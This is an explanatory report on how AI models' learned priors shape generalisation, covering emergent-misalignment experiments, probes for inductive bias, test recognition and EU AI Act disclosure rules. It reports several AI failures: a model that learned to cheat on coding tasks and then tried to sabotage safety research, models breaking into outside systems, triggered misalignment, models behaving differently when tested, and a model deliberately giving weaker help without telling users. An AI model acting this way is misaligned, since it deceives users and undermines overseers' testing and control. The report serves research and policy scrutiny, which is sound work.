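None of these studies changed the prior, so they cannot show that it caused the differences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) did change it, in an artificial world small enough to control all of the training. The prompts are sequences of tokens from 10 invented domains. Each of the 12 tasks has two acceptable answers, such as the last step in a sequence or the first. The researchers arbitrarily labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned".

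Researchers pretrained a network the size of GPT-2-small, which is very small by current standards, on a mixture of aligned and misaligned answers. They trained it next to give the aligned answer everywhere, and after that to give the misaligned answer on one task in one domain. They then measured how far the misaligned answer spread to other domains.

For the easiest task, the pretraining mixture made little difference. The rate of misaligned answers in other domains rose by 15 to 18 percentage points whether such answers made up 32.5% of the pretraining data or all of it. For the hardest task, the rise was about 7 points at 32.5% and 15 points at 100%. The rise in other domains also grew from 20% to 37% of the rise where the researchers taught the misaligned answer, so the network's better learning there does not fully explain the difference.

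All of these networks had gone through the same alignment training before the last step. Pretraining can therefore leave differences that alignment training does not erase and that only appear after further fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence that earlier data affect later generalisation, and it gives developers a reason to consider safety when they choose pretraining data. But neither answer in this world is harmful, the networks are tiny, and the effect depended on the task. It is too early to estimate how large the effect would be in a model that people use.

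### Length, format and other confounds

Several groups have questioned how much the findings on emergent misalignment reflect the details of the datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment, and about 40 safe examples at first seemed to reverse it and to protect the model against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round made the model misaligned again.

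Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier papers implied. Their evidence mainly weakens claims of a quick and lasting cure, since risky advice still caused misalignment after the correction. They also tested only one model. In experiments with ordinary language, Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any domain and task brought misalignment close to zero, so misaligned models do seem able to recover.

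However, further training on good behaviour may remove less misalignment than it appears to. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The models then did much better on the standard questions, but some misalignment remained when a prompt resembled the original training data. Evans described a related case to Qureshi, in which a model was trained on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they also included something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry, which is a broader condition than the one in the training data.

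The format of the training examples also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content, and similar format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets share one internal direction for general misalignment, which researchers can remove to improve behaviour. Li and colleagues found that the directions were very similar across datasets of advice or ordinary chat, but had little or no similarity to those from some datasets in code format. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code version of the same model increased them to 15.3%. Models may become broadly misaligned in several ways, and the format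 of the training data may affect which of these they learn.

Measurement is another source of doubt. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several harmless datasets from real use and still found emergent misalignment by the usual method. After reading the model's answers, they concluded that the method had overestimated the misalignment by counting responses that did not fit the definition.

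### What survives the controls

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the broadest check so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each resulting model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

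If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the benchmark's score is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is the increase in an unwanted behaviour's rate divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The controls scored close to zero, while the average scores for models trained on bad answers ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The table shows four of the eight models.

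| Model | Average score Δ | Change in capability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The result for Ministral is hard to interpret because the model also lost capability, and a less capable model gives more wrong answers. Llama lost much less capability and still became considerably worse behaved. The result for Qwen3.8 may reflect the fine-tuning method more than the model's prior. Its architecture differs from that of the other models, and the adapter left part of the processing in 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size, although Evans recalled that insecure code affected GPT-4.1 far more than GPT-4o.

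The benchmark also shows that a single misalignment rate can miss other changes in behavior. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that made the effect famous, yet it raised the average discrimination score by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

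The matched controls make it hard to dismiss emergent misalignment as an artefact. Training a model on harmful answers about a narrow subject can make it behave worse on subjects the training never touched, while training it on good answers to the same prompts mostly does not. The effect also occurs with training that researchers did not design to cause it. Evans told Qureshi about an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and later tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. It is much less certain how large the effect is and whether every case involves the same evil character.

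The case for learned priors rests mainly on two experiments. Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn a narrow behaviour under a penalty but drifts away from it once the penalty is removed. Askin and colleagues changed the pretraining data and found that later misalignment spread further on a hard task. Both support the view that a model's earlier training helps determine how it generalises from new examples. Nearly all the detailed measurements come from open models and small adapters, so they may not apply to the much longer training that leading developers use.

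Forecasting remains the weak point. Zhang and colleagues had to fit their predictor to the scores of models that had already undergone the harmful training. Distance from the training data requires no such fitting, but it only indicates which questions an unwanted behaviour is likely to affect. Someone who measured it for the bird names would still not have known to ask the model how many states there were.

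## Tests that reveal a model's prior

Most of the experts surveyed failed to predict emergent misalignment. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for such tendencies directly, called an inductive bias probe. Researchers train copies of a model on many small, made-up tasks and see how the copies handle cases that the tasks left open.

### How the probe works

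The tester first chooses a world model, which is a set of possible states and a rule that says which state each input leads to. In a board game, an input could be the list of moves so far and the state would be the resulting position. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
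2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on this dataset.
3. Record the copy's answers on new inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels (Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each), then compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

If m_D(x) is the answer to input x from the copy trained on dataset D, the two scores are:

respecting state = share of cases where m_D(x) = m_D(x′), for x and x′ in the same state

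distinguishing state = 1 − share of cases where m_D(x) = m_D(x′), for x and x′ in different states

For example, suppose a piece starts on the left one of two squares and can move right, move left or stay. Each dataset has only two examples: "stay", which leaves the piece on the left square, and "right", which moves it to the right square. The tester then asks the model about four longer inputs. Suppose the model ignores where the piece ends up and only checks whether the word "right" appears.

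| Labels for left and right squares | stay, stay (left) | right, left (left) | right, stay (right) | stay, right (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs that end on the left get the same answer in two of the four datasets, and the two that end on the right get the same answer in all four, so the score for respecting state is 6/8, or 0.75. The four pairs of inputs that end on different squares get matching answers in 12 of 16 cases, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

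A model that tracked the piece would score 1 and 0.5, because half the datasets give both squares the same label. A model that always answered 0 would score 1 and 0, so the probe needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Orbits, lattices and Othello

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

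In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on simple functions of this state and compared them with a learner that had direct access to the state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

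The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They then had a program search for a formula that matched its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

In this formula, the force doesn't depend on distance. A simple learner with access to the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

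The other experiments used the two scores. The lattice is a longer version of the example above, with up to five squares in a row. In the table, the LSTM is an older network that reads its input one item at a time, and Mamba-2 is a newer one that also carries a running summary forward.

| Network | Lattice, respecting state | Lattice, distinguishing state | Othello, respecting state | Othello, distinguishing state |
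|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Each pretrained network's top predicted move was legal every time on the lattice and over 99% of the time in Othello. Anyone who checked only whether moves were legal would have concluded that the networks had learned the structure of the board.

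Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping Othello boards by which moves they allow. A network can predict a legal next move without telling apart two boards that allow the same moves. The transformer's scores for distinguishing boards support their suspicion: 0.46 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores tend to do better on new Othello tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But the scores don't measure how much a network has learned in general. The transformer without pretraining scored at least as well on Othello as the pretrained one, yet it did much worse when both were trained to predict which player had more pieces (75% against 96%).

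A poor score can also mean that the network learned a different world model from the one the tester chose. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simpler set of orbits. When a network could see the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from its activations with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When a network could see only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network that saw 100 positions had learned something like Kepler's geometry, which a test for Newton's laws alone would have missed. Learning this geometry also made its long-range predictions more accurate.

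Liu and colleagues also trace part of the original failure to the input format. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours.

### Pointing the probe at safety

Vafa and colleagues did not test assumptions that matter for safety, but their method could be extended to do so. For example, an office assistant might receive requests to delete a folder, and the state would be whether the folder's owner has approved. The tester would fine-tune copies of the model on requests labeled "blue" if approved and "green" if not, or the reverse, and see how the copies label new requests. If every approved request in the training data came from a manager and every unapproved one from a trainee, the copies' labels for approved requests from trainees would show whether the model relies more readily on approval or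 on rank.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Si and colleagues gave language models examples that two features explained equally well, along with instructions meant to favour one of them. The instructions had some effect, but strong preferences from pretraining were hard to override.

A good score on the office test would show that the model readily uses approval to sort requests, but the same model might still delete a folder without approval. The probe requires fine-tuning many copies of a model, which a developer could do with its own models but outsiders usually cannot do with a leading one. Vafa and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten force values for each solar system in a prompt and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, though all three models are now well out of date.

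### Feeding answers back as evidence

Another method, iterated learning, needs only prompts. Psychologists developed it to study people's expectations. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To find the model's prior for how long men live, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the answer, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 separate chains.

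The most common answers were close to those people give in the same experiment. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of pharaohs more accurately than people, who overestimate them because they assume modern lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains on future events, and the median date for superhuman AI was 2042.

The method works because a Bayesian learner's prior is the one distribution that a round leaves unchanged. Suppose the current guess h already follows the prior p(h). The experimenter draws data d with probability p(d | h), and the learner draws a new guess h′ from its posterior p(h′ | d). The new guess then has the distribution:

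Σ p(d) · p(h′ | d) = p(h′), summing over all possible data d

If the chain can get from any guess to any other, it approaches this distribution from every starting point.

Suppose a learner is 80% sure a coin is fair and 20% sure it has two heads. Each round has one toss. If the current guess is "fair", the toss lands heads half the time, and after heads the learner's posterior for "two-headed" is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3. After tails it is zero. The chain moves from "fair" to "two-headed" with probability 1/6 and from "two-headed" to "fair" with probability 2/3. These moves balance when the guess is "two-headed" exactly 20% of the time. A chain that starts at "two-headed" has a 33% chance of being there after one round, 22% after two and 20.4% after three.

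### When the chain settles on something else

The proof assumes that the learner samples its guesses from its posterior distribution. If the learner above always chose the most likely hypothesis instead, it would guess "fair" after every toss, and the experimenter would conclude that its prior gave "fair" a probability of 100%.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, argue that something similar explains one of Zhu and Griffiths's results for GPT-4. Zhu and Griffiths told the model how many of ten coin tosses had landed heads, asked how many heads to expect in 100 more, and used the answer to simulate the next ten. As they repeated this, the chains of answers drifted towards coins that always or never land heads, much as they do with people. Zhu and Griffiths inferred that GPT-4's prior favours such coins.

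But suppose a model repeats the proportion it has seen, so that seven heads in ten tosses leads to a forecast of 70 in 100. If the next ten tosses are drawn at that rate, they will contain seven heads on average, but sometimes more or fewer. Once a round comes out all heads or all tails, every later round will be the same. Because the expected number of heads stays at seven throughout, the chain has a 70% chance of ending at all heads and a 30% chance of ending at all tails, whatever the model's prior.

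Cui and Yu vary the starting value and check whether the end result changes. For GPT-4o-mini it did, roughly as this calculation predicts. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B gave stable results, but their answers did not cluster at the extremes. The Claude models' answers centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o passed the check by always ending near all heads, but Cui and Yu doubt that its prior favours two-headed coins. It avoided predicting zero heads, so the chain could get stuck only at all heads. Passing the check therefore does not establish that the results reveal a model's prior. On lifespans, all six models gave stable results, so that part of the earlier work looks sounder, although Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4.

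A language model's answers may not fit any single prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) shows that a chain of this general kind still converges when the model's answers are inconsistent with each other, but it converges to a compromise among them. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) defines such a chain by the model, the prompt template and the sampling settings together, so a result may not carry over to another prompt. The coin prompt began with an instruction to imagine being a participant in a psychology experiment, so the model's answers may partly be predictions of how a participant would behave.

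A more convincing check is whether the prior elicited by a chain predicts the model's answers to other questions. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with judgements about causes. For causes that prevent an effect, predictions from the elicited prior correlated at 0.79 with GPT-4's judgements, against 0.72 for a uniform prior. For causes that produce an effect, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85, so the elicited prior hardly helped.

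### Using answer probabilities

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) avoid chains by using the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. They use questions that cannot be answered from the information given. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them had trouble with his phone. The possible answers are the stereotyped one, the opposite one and "unknown".

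The standard score for this test measures how far a model leans towards the stereotype. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored similarly on disability and religion. Cheng and colleagues found that it seldom chose "unknown" on disability questions and split its answers between the other two options, whereas on religion questions it mostly chose "unknown" but its other answers leaned towards the stereotype. A developer would probably want to fix these problems in different ways.

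The method can miss strong biases that cancel out across questions. When the questions contain no evidence either way, the estimate is essentially the model's average log odds across them. If a model strongly favoured the stereotype on half the questions and strongly opposed it on the other half, the average would look balanced, and with enough questions the error margin would still be narrow.

### Looking inside the network

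All these tests infer a model's prior from its answers. If researchers understood a network completely, they could in principle predict its response to any input, even an untested one. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing this understanding by breaking networks into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

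Translating a network's internal activity into text has worked better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the network's later activity, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the result to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words.

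These tools can show what a model represents while handling one request, but a prior concerns how it would handle many requests, most of which nobody has made. For instance, a readout taken while the bird-name model discusses birds would not reveal how it would answer a question about the number of states.

Finding information inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added noise to the predictions of a perfect simulator of a cart balancing a pole. They could still read the cart's state perfectly from the system's internal variables, although its predictions and its control of the pole got worse. Vafa and colleagues note that in Othello, a probe's success depends on whether the researcher looks for black and white pieces or for the current player's and the opponent's pieces. The inductive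 bias probe gives the same score for both descriptions, because it only tests whether two inputs lead to the same state.

### Missing hypotheses and models that recognise tests

In nearly all of this work, the tester has to supply the hypotheses. Vafa and colleagues list the need to specify a world model as a limitation, and Cheng and colleagues could find only preferences among the three kinds of answer they had defined. Liu and colleagues found Kepler's ellipses because they knew from four centuries of astronomy to look for them. Nobody has a comparable source of hypotheses about how a model might misread its instructions. More open-ended tests may help. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) used chains to draw whole sentences from an early language model, and argues that such probing can reveal oddities that a fixed benchmark would miss.

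A model that recognises tests is a harder problem, because more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 89% chance that a model is safe everywhere, a 10% chance that it is openly unsafe and a 1% chance that it is unsafe except when tested. If the model passes enough tests to rule out its being openly unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe except when tested rises to 1/90, or about 1.1%, and stays there however many more tests the model passes.

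Developers try to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic, for example, made the scenarios more realistic in Petri 2.0, a version of its automated auditing tool announced on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The probes in this section would be easy to spot, since few real users ask for 12 rounds of coin forecasts or train a model on random labels. Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda writes that Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his team. If a readout shows that a model has recognised a test, the tester knows not to rely on the result. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test, because the tools can miss them.

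## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders usually cannot fine-tune copies of a leading model or read its activations, so most of what they know about its design comes from documents. Developers publish some of these documents by choice, and the European Union's AI Act requires others.

### Assumptions in the AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both require developers to document their assumptions. For general-purpose models, *Annex XI* requires a record of "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers must also document the architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data sources and what they designed the model to optimise for. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk,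 they must add evaluation results and, where applicable, describe their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning.

The list for high-risk systems, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, repeats the phrase about design choices. It extends the phrase to assumptions about the people the developer expects customers to use the system on, and adds "foreseeable unintended outcomes".

Neither annex mentions priors or inductive biases, but a prior is a kind of assumption, so the wording could cover priors. Whether a developer can comply depends on the kind of prior. Suppose a lender's program starts by assuming that 5% of applicants in one group and 10% in another will default. The developer can record both figures and the reasons for them, and a regulator can check them against repayment records. If the lender used a neural network instead, there would be no such figures to record or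 check.

### Who sees the documents, and when

The public sees very little of this documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of general-purpose models must show their Annex XI documents on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on a model get a separate set of documents, and everyone else gets a summary of the training content. The documents for high-risk systems are meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products, according to the Commission's *Article 11* page. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for these documents.

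Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use, don't have to prepare the Annex XI documents unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption partly makes sense because outsiders can run far more tests on open weights than on a written description. But it also excuses developers from explaining their reasons and assumptions, which nobody can determine from the weights.

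The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing the wording of either annex. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the dates for general-purpose models.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Document new general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Face fines for failing to do so | In force since 2 August 2026 |
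| Document general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Document high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (postponed) |
| Document high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (postponed) |

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to document its assumptions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

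The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

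In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Virkkunen described questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Nothing public suggests that the AI Office has yet asked a developer to defend its design assumptions.

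The Commission's guidelines also leave out most fine-tuning. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the duties of a general-purpose developer only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Now take a model with 100 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this needs:

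6 × 10^11 × 3,000,000 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

The computation threshold is nearly two million times higher, yet training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Computation is a reasonable measure of a company's contribution to a model, but it poorly reflects how much the company has changed the model's behaviour. Annex IV will eventually require documentation if the modified model is used in a high-risk system, but an ordinary chatbot could fall outside both sets of rules.

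### Seven hundred words of reasons

Developers can meet their documentation duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The table shows the fields most relevant to a model's prior. Developers share information meant for authorities only when the AI Office asks for it, and a request must state its purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

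| What the developer describes | Suggested length | Authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model, with reasons and assumptions | 100 words | Yes | No |
| Training process, with assumptions and what the model optimises for | 400 words | Yes | No |
| How and why the developer made key training choices | 200 words | Yes | No |
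| How the developer obtained and selected data | 300 words | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and processing of data | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for dealing with biases in the data | 200 words | Yes | No |

The three fields for reasons and assumptions have a suggested total length of 700 words. A company that builds a medical assistant on the model sees none of these fields, although it may have the greatest need to know what the developer assumed.

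In the form's sample answer on the training process, an imaginary developer starts from random weights and uses the Adam optimiser. It trains the model to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, then makes ten passes over a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values". The optimiser and the training data affect the prior, but the quoted phrase states only a purpose. Readers can't tell from it which values the preferences favour, or what the model will do where they give no guidance. The form has no field for how the developer expects the model to behave in cases unlike its training data.

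The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency rules. Meta does not appear on the list.

### What the laboratories publish

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about the tests it ran. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic says the training data is "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In the introduction, Anthropic calls the model a large language model but gives no parameter count. In the contents page of the Claude Opus 5 card, the sections on training data, crowd workers and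 the usage policy all begin on page 10, so the account of the training data takes up less than a page.

Anthropic describes its intentions in a separate document, a constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness and sets a few hard constraints that Claude must never break. It is also unusually direct about generalisation. Anthropic explains that it generally prefers teaching values and judgement to rigid rules, because training on a narrow rule can change the model's wider picture of itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this is no use to the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this concern plausible, but they don't show that teaching values avoids the problem.

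OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, sets out whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict and illustrates the intended behaviour with many worked examples. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 versions that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

| | Training data | Architecture | Intended values | Expected generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude system cards, 2026 | Broad types of source | "Large language model" | Mainly in the constitution | Test results, many from simulated cases |
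| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Outline of the training stages | Almost nothing | Detailed, with reasons | Reasons for preferring values to rules |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Detailed, with examples | Readers must infer it from the examples |

The constitution and the Model Spec are evidence of what the companies want, but only weak evidence of a model's prior, because training on a principle doesn't ensure that the model learns it as intended. For example, Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that this was the first of its models to criticise the rule that it must obey hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. Nobody could have predicted that criticism from the text of the rule. Criticising a rule is different from breaking it, though, and a model that can explain its disagreement may be easier to oversee than one that can't.

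The cards come closer to evidence about a prior because they report what models did, but a single set of results can be hard to interpret. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had the best score of any so far on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. But the coding and computer-use results in the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) include the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. Opus 5.5 also helped most often with legitimate security work, so it may have been more likely to comply with requests of both kinds, which would improve its results only on some tests. Anthropic ran the coding and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results are better evidence about the model than about the product.

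Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thus learned something from the models' conduct that its earlier testing had not established. By the time of Opus 5.5, it had added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests. This is sensible, but it covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

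Outside evaluators fill few of these gaps. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release and had ten business days of access for capability tests. METR looked at whether the model would greatly speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Other companies have published less than Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In late 2025 he had contrasted Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages for Claude Opus 4.5, and complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that both companies described tests without giving the results. A longer card gives critics more to check, but it may add little about the prior if nearly all of it concerns capabilities and safeguards.

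### How much should developers disclose?

Disclosure works best for choices a developer made on purpose. At its release, Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with some work on building highly capable AI, without any notice to users, who could easily have mistaken this for a lack of ability. The system card did disclose the practice. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the practice caused controversy and that Anthropic has since modified it.

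Fuller documentation would also help researchers compare models. To explain why open models differed so widely on the EMERGE benchmark, researchers need details of how developers trained each one. The EU's form would put these details in a standard order, but only officials can see the completed forms.

Writing down assumptions before release can also help hold developers accountable. A developer that has recorded an assumption can't easily deny making it later. If the assumption turns out to be false, a court or regulator can ask what evidence the developer had for it at the time.

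Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold some of this. The exact proportions of a training mix may have cost millions of dollars in experiments, and a competitor could copy them quickly. But a competitor would probably gain little from a few hundred words on why a developer chose its general approach. Misuse is a more serious concern for some details. An attacker who can slip examples into training data would benefit from knowing which narrow examples change a model's behaviour broadly. Publishing test scenarios in full also makes it easier for later models to recognise them. These are reasons to show sensitive material to regulators and vetted researchers first, but they don't justify keeping it from everyone.

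A harder limit on disclosure is that developers don't know the implicit prior themselves. The result of the insecure-code experiment surprised the researchers who ran it. Even under stricter rules on honesty or completeness, they could have truthfully completed every field of the EU's form without mentioning malice.

Developers could still disclose how well they understand their models. Before fine-tuning a model, a company could record how it expects the model to answer a few hundred questions on subjects outside the training data, then publish the forecasts beside the results. This would not reveal the model's weights or data mix. Repeated bad forecasts would help anyone deciding how far to trust the company's other assurances. Good forecasts would be weaker evidence, since the company chooses the questions and may miss the ones that matter. Annex XI's phrase "assumptions made" seems broad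 enough to cover such forecasts, but the Commission doesn't ask for them in its form.

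## Proposals for building systems with better priors

Developers who cannot describe a model's prior might still be able to build a model whose assumptions people can read, or at least influence. Proposals range from adding a line to each training prompt to replacing the network's prior with a written text. Researchers have tested the modest proposals, but so far the support for the ambitious ones is mostly argument.

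### Writing the prior down

Christiano's remedy for a learner that finds a better reasoner inside itself was to give it a prior closer to people's own. In 2020 he suggested a way to do this, called "Learning the prior". It is meant for cases where a system learns from one kind of data, such as the past, and must make predictions about another, such as the future. People might handle the new cases sensibly if they could first study all the old data, but there is far too much of it. Christiano would therefore search for a background text, Z, that contains what they would have learned:

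choose Z to maximise log prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Here prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the text Z before seeing the data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) is the probability they give to the recorded answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, assuming the text is true. Nobody has to read all the data, because each term concerns one text or one example. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a search uses them to find the best text. People then use that text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and another network imitates them on the rest. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, the networks only fill in gaps between human judgements on similar cases, and people use the text to generalise from old cases to new ones.

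Suppose a council wants to predict when a riverside road will flood, and has records for 50 days. Text A says that the road floods after more than 40 mm of rain in two days. Text B says that it floods when the neighbouring café's car park is empty. Floods keep customers away, so B fits the records slightly better. A person using B gives each recorded outcome a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.9 using A. But before seeing the records, the person thought A had a 10% chance of being true and B only 0.1%. The table converts these probabilities into bits, and the text with the lower total is preferred.

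| | Text A (rain) | Text B (car park) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the prior | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Cost of 50 days of records | 7.6 | 3.7 |
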